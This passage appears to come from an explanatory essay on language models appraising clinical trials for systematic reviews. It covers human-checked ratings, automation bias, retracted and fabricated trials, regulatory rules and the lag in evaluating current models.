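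Many of a model's appraisal errors would not change the clinical advice, because reviewers often keep trials at high risk of bias when their results match the others, and one trial among 30 matters little. But nobody knows how often such errors do change the advice. Altammami and colleagues found that research on automating guidelines largely lacked evidence on clinical safety, workflow integration and cost-effectiveness.

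### When people check the ratings

Most proposals for using these models have a person check the output. *Accuracy and Efficiency of Machine Learning-Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessments* (2022), a randomised trial that predates today's models, is the best test of this arrangement for risk of bias. Between 2018 and 2020, reviewers doing real reviews received either a blank form or one that RobotReviewer had already filled in. Seven of the 15 teams completed the trial, covering 145 studies. Assessments were accurate 88.8% of the time with RobotReviewer and 90.2% without it, a difference of −1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −9.3 to 6.5).

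This result is mildly reassuring because it suggests that reviewers did not simply accept RobotReviewer's suggestions. In the figures cited earlier, RobotReviewer agreed with people only 65% of the time, so reviewers who always accepted its suggestions would probably have scored well below 88.8%. The time savings were small, if any. RobotReviewer saved an average of 1.4 minutes per assessment, with an interval from 5.2 minutes saved to 2.4 minutes lost.

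Researchers report larger savings when they count only the model's time. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping*, o3-mini rated 33 articles on 22 criteria in about three hours and 40 minutes, for less than $6. Two people working in duplicate took about 40 hours and cost about $650. The model's ratings were right 91.9% of the time on average, which leaves about 59 errors among 726 ratings, or nearly two per article. The comparison leaves out the time a reviewer would need to find those errors among mostly correct ratings. Gandhi and colleagues didn't measure time, and concede that checking o3's many flags could take longer than rating the trials from scratch.

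A newer randomised trial, *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, included the human's time but tested data extraction, an easier task. People took 27.5 minutes on average with the model and 34.5 without it. The difference was not statistically significant, and every extracted item was correct in both conditions.

It is not yet known whether reviewers defer to a language model's wrong ratings, but the evidence from diagnosis is discouraging. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.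 These doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points. That difference is averaged over all six cases, so if the errors lowered scores only in the three cases where they were planted, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the doctors consulted the model, so the loss among those who read the flawed advice may have been larger.

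Experience only partly protects readers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

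Wrong ratings could be easier or harder to catch in appraisal than errors in these other tasks. A reviewer can check a quotation against the trial report, which is easier than re-reading a mammogram. But many RoB 2 answers are judgements about what probably happened, and a plausible explanation is hard to refute when the report doesn't mention what happened. Researchers could test this by planting wrong ratings among correct ones, as the diagnostic trial did, and counting how many of the wrong ones reviewers correct.

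Review teams are already using models without waiting for such a trial. For *Impact of nutritional factors on the pharmacokinetics of ADHD medication*, one person and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated each study separately, and the person then re-examined every disagreement. The reviewer couldn't see the model's ratings until both had finished, so those ratings couldn't influence the reviewer's first judgment. For *Efficacy and Safety of Vagus Nerve Stimulation for Hospitalized COVID-19 Patients*, four AI systems rated the trials, Claude Opus 4.5 merged their ratings in two rounds, and people reviewed the result. This arrangement is riskier because the reviewers started from a finished answer. All four systems also ran on models from two companies, so they may have shared errors that merging could not remove. The team didn't calculate how well the systems agreed.

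Gandhi and colleagues' published ratings give an idea of what parallel rating adds. o3 and the original reviewers each identified five of the panel's 11 high-risk trials, and three of these were the same. If the original reviewers had re-examined the 14 trials that only o3 flagged, they could have found two more high-risk trials, but they would still have missed the four that neither had flagged.

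### Fabricated and retracted trials

Even a perfect RoB 2 assessment can rate a fabricated trial as being at low risk of bias. The tool's questions are about how investigators ran the trial, and someone who makes up the data can also falsely report a computer-generated randomization sequence, sealed envelopes and complete follow-up. Cochrane acknowledges that risk-of-bias tools are not designed to detect false data and fail to do so.

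*INSPECT-SR* (Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues, 2025) presents a separate tool for this purpose, with 21 checks in four domains. Three checks concern notices published after the article, such as a retraction. Five cover the trial's conduct, governance and transparency, two cover the text and figures, and 11 cover the results. Reviewers rate each domain as raising no concerns, some concerns or serious concerns, and then rate the trial overall. No algorithm turns the answers into ratings, although a retraction is usually enough for a rating of serious concerns.

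The developers recommend applying INSPECT-SR before assessing risk of bias. Reviewers exclude trials that raise serious concerns, and test whether the review's result changes when they also exclude trials that raise some concerns. The tool cannot prove fraud, because honest errors can also make data unusable.

Software can do some of this work, such as looking up retractions and checking arithmetic. For example, if an article reports that 26.0% of 88 people had weekly migraine, the figure is impossible, since 22 people would be 25.0% and 23 would be 26.1%. This help would be valuable because testers of INSPECT-SR took a median of 45 minutes per trial. At that rate, two reviewers who each assessed 20 trials would spend 30 hours between them before starting on risk of bias. The developers submitted the tool for Cochrane's formal endorsement in 2025, according to Cochrane's *New tool detects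 problematic trials before they distort evidence*.

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, found 847 systematic reviews that had pooled at least one retracted trial, and recalculated 3,902 meta-analyses without the retracted trials. The direction of the effect changed in 8.4% of these meta-analyses, and its statistical significance changed in 16.0%. Guideline developers had used evidence from 68 of the seriously distorted reviews, across 157 documents. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* cites a finding that only 5% of affected reviews were corrected after a retraction.

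These figures also suggest that wrongly accepting a single trial can change a meta-analysis's result. Most of the results kept the same direction and significance, but those based on fewer trials were more likely to change.

AI tools make the problem worse if they cite retracted trials without a warning. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested the free versions of nine tools in mid-2025 on 15 retracted articles, most of them medical. They asked each tool five questions per article, requesting an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the retracted article, then asking whether it had been retracted and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight of the 15 articles. Three tools sold for research (Consensus, SciSpace and ScienceOS) did so for none. In *AI misuse of retracted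 literature*, researchers wrote one question based on each of 93 retracted stem cell papers, and ChatGPT-4o relied on retracted work in 74 of its answers. DeepSeek did so only once, but perhaps because it seldom found the retracted paper.

Developers could fix much of this without improving a model's judgement. They could have code check every cited article against a database of retractions, as Labenbacher and colleagues recommend. The check would still miss unreliable trials that haven't been retracted. The retracted trials that Xu and colleagues studied had been in print for a median of 21 months before journals withdrew them, and many unreliable trials are never retracted.

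### Whether the result fits the patient

GRADE's check for indirectness is about groups of patients, but a doctor has to consider one person, whose risk may be far from the trials' average. Suppose the migraine tablet's risk ratio of 0.86 holds for everyone. The tablet would prevent weekly migraine in about 110 of 1,000 people who have an 80% chance of it, but in only about 14 of 1,000 people who have a 10% chance. About 100 people in each group would become drowsy.

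The panel in the example set its threshold at 60 and recommended against the tablet, but that recommendation is poor advice for the first group. A model that repeats it regardless of how often the patient has attacks would give that group the same poor advice, even if reviewers had appraised the trials well.

Patients with the same risk can also want different things. A lorry driver may refuse any drug that causes drowsiness, while someone who loses a day's work to each attack may accept one for a much smaller benefit than the panel required. To let patients make this choice, a model has to explain the benefit and harm in numbers and ask what matters to them. Risk-of-bias scores can't measure whether it does this.

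### Answer services and official rules

Some doctors now get their evidence from AI answer services. OpenEvidence, one of the best known, is open only to healthcare professionals. Labenbacher and colleagues tested it separately on the articles it covered from their set of 15. It did well on the topic overviews but was poor at identifying retracted articles. They didn't ask about the certainty of the evidence, so the test doesn't show whether OpenEvidence would tell a doctor who asks about a treatment that the trials behind it are weak. An evaluator could find out by asking it questions from recent Cochrane reviews and checking its wording, as Gumus did with open-weight agents.

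Whether such services display an appraisal also matters for regulation. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that makes recommendations to health professionals from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for the recommendation. In practice, a doctor with a patient waiting can do this only if the service shows how it rated each study and why, although a list of citations alone seems to satisfy the condition. Minozzi's experienced raters needed 28 minutes to assess one outcome of one trial, so the doctor wouldn't have time to appraise six trials from a list of citations.

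In a 2025 joint position statement, Cochrane and three partner organisations endorsed RAISE, a set of recommendations on responsible AI use in evidence synthesis. Under the statement, reviewers remain responsible for the review, must oversee the AI and must report any use of it that makes or suggests judgements, including risk-of-bias ratings. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), the body that decides which treatments England's health service should fund, gave similar guidance in 2024 to companies submitting evidence. It told them to use AI only where it adds demonstrable value, and to support human work rather than replace it.

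These rules make clear who is accountable, but they don't set how accurate a model has to be. The evidence on deference gives reason to doubt that oversight alone will catch a model's errors.

### Tests of outdated models

Setting an accuracy threshold would also require results for the models in use. In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) examined 11,628 articles published between January 2023 and June 2026. About half named a model in the title or abstract. Among these, the average time from the release of the newest model named to the article's publication rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) at the start of the period to 6.08 quarters (about 18 months) at the end.

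Randomised trials, which give the firmest evidence, lagged further. The median trial evaluated a model released 21 months before publication. The trials lagged overall because 62% of them tested a model family that its developer had discontinued, compared with 16% of preprints. Slow research doesn't seem to explain the lag, because randomised trials of families still in development were no further behind than other studies of such families. Only 22 trials were in that group, however. Half the trials also didn't specify the version clearly enough to identify the model.

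The RobotReviewer trial of assisted risk-of-bias rating ended in 2020, before any of the language models discussed here existed. It tested a classifier that can't write a persuasive justification for a wrong rating. Its reassuring result on accuracy may therefore not carry over to current models.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest that trialists commit to the newest model available when they register the protocol, or design the trial so they can replace the model partway through. For appraisal, researchers could also keep a private set of trial reports that several expert teams have rated, and run each new model on it within days of release. That would keep the accuracy figures current, but finding out how reviewers respond to the new model's mistakes would still take a trial with people in it.
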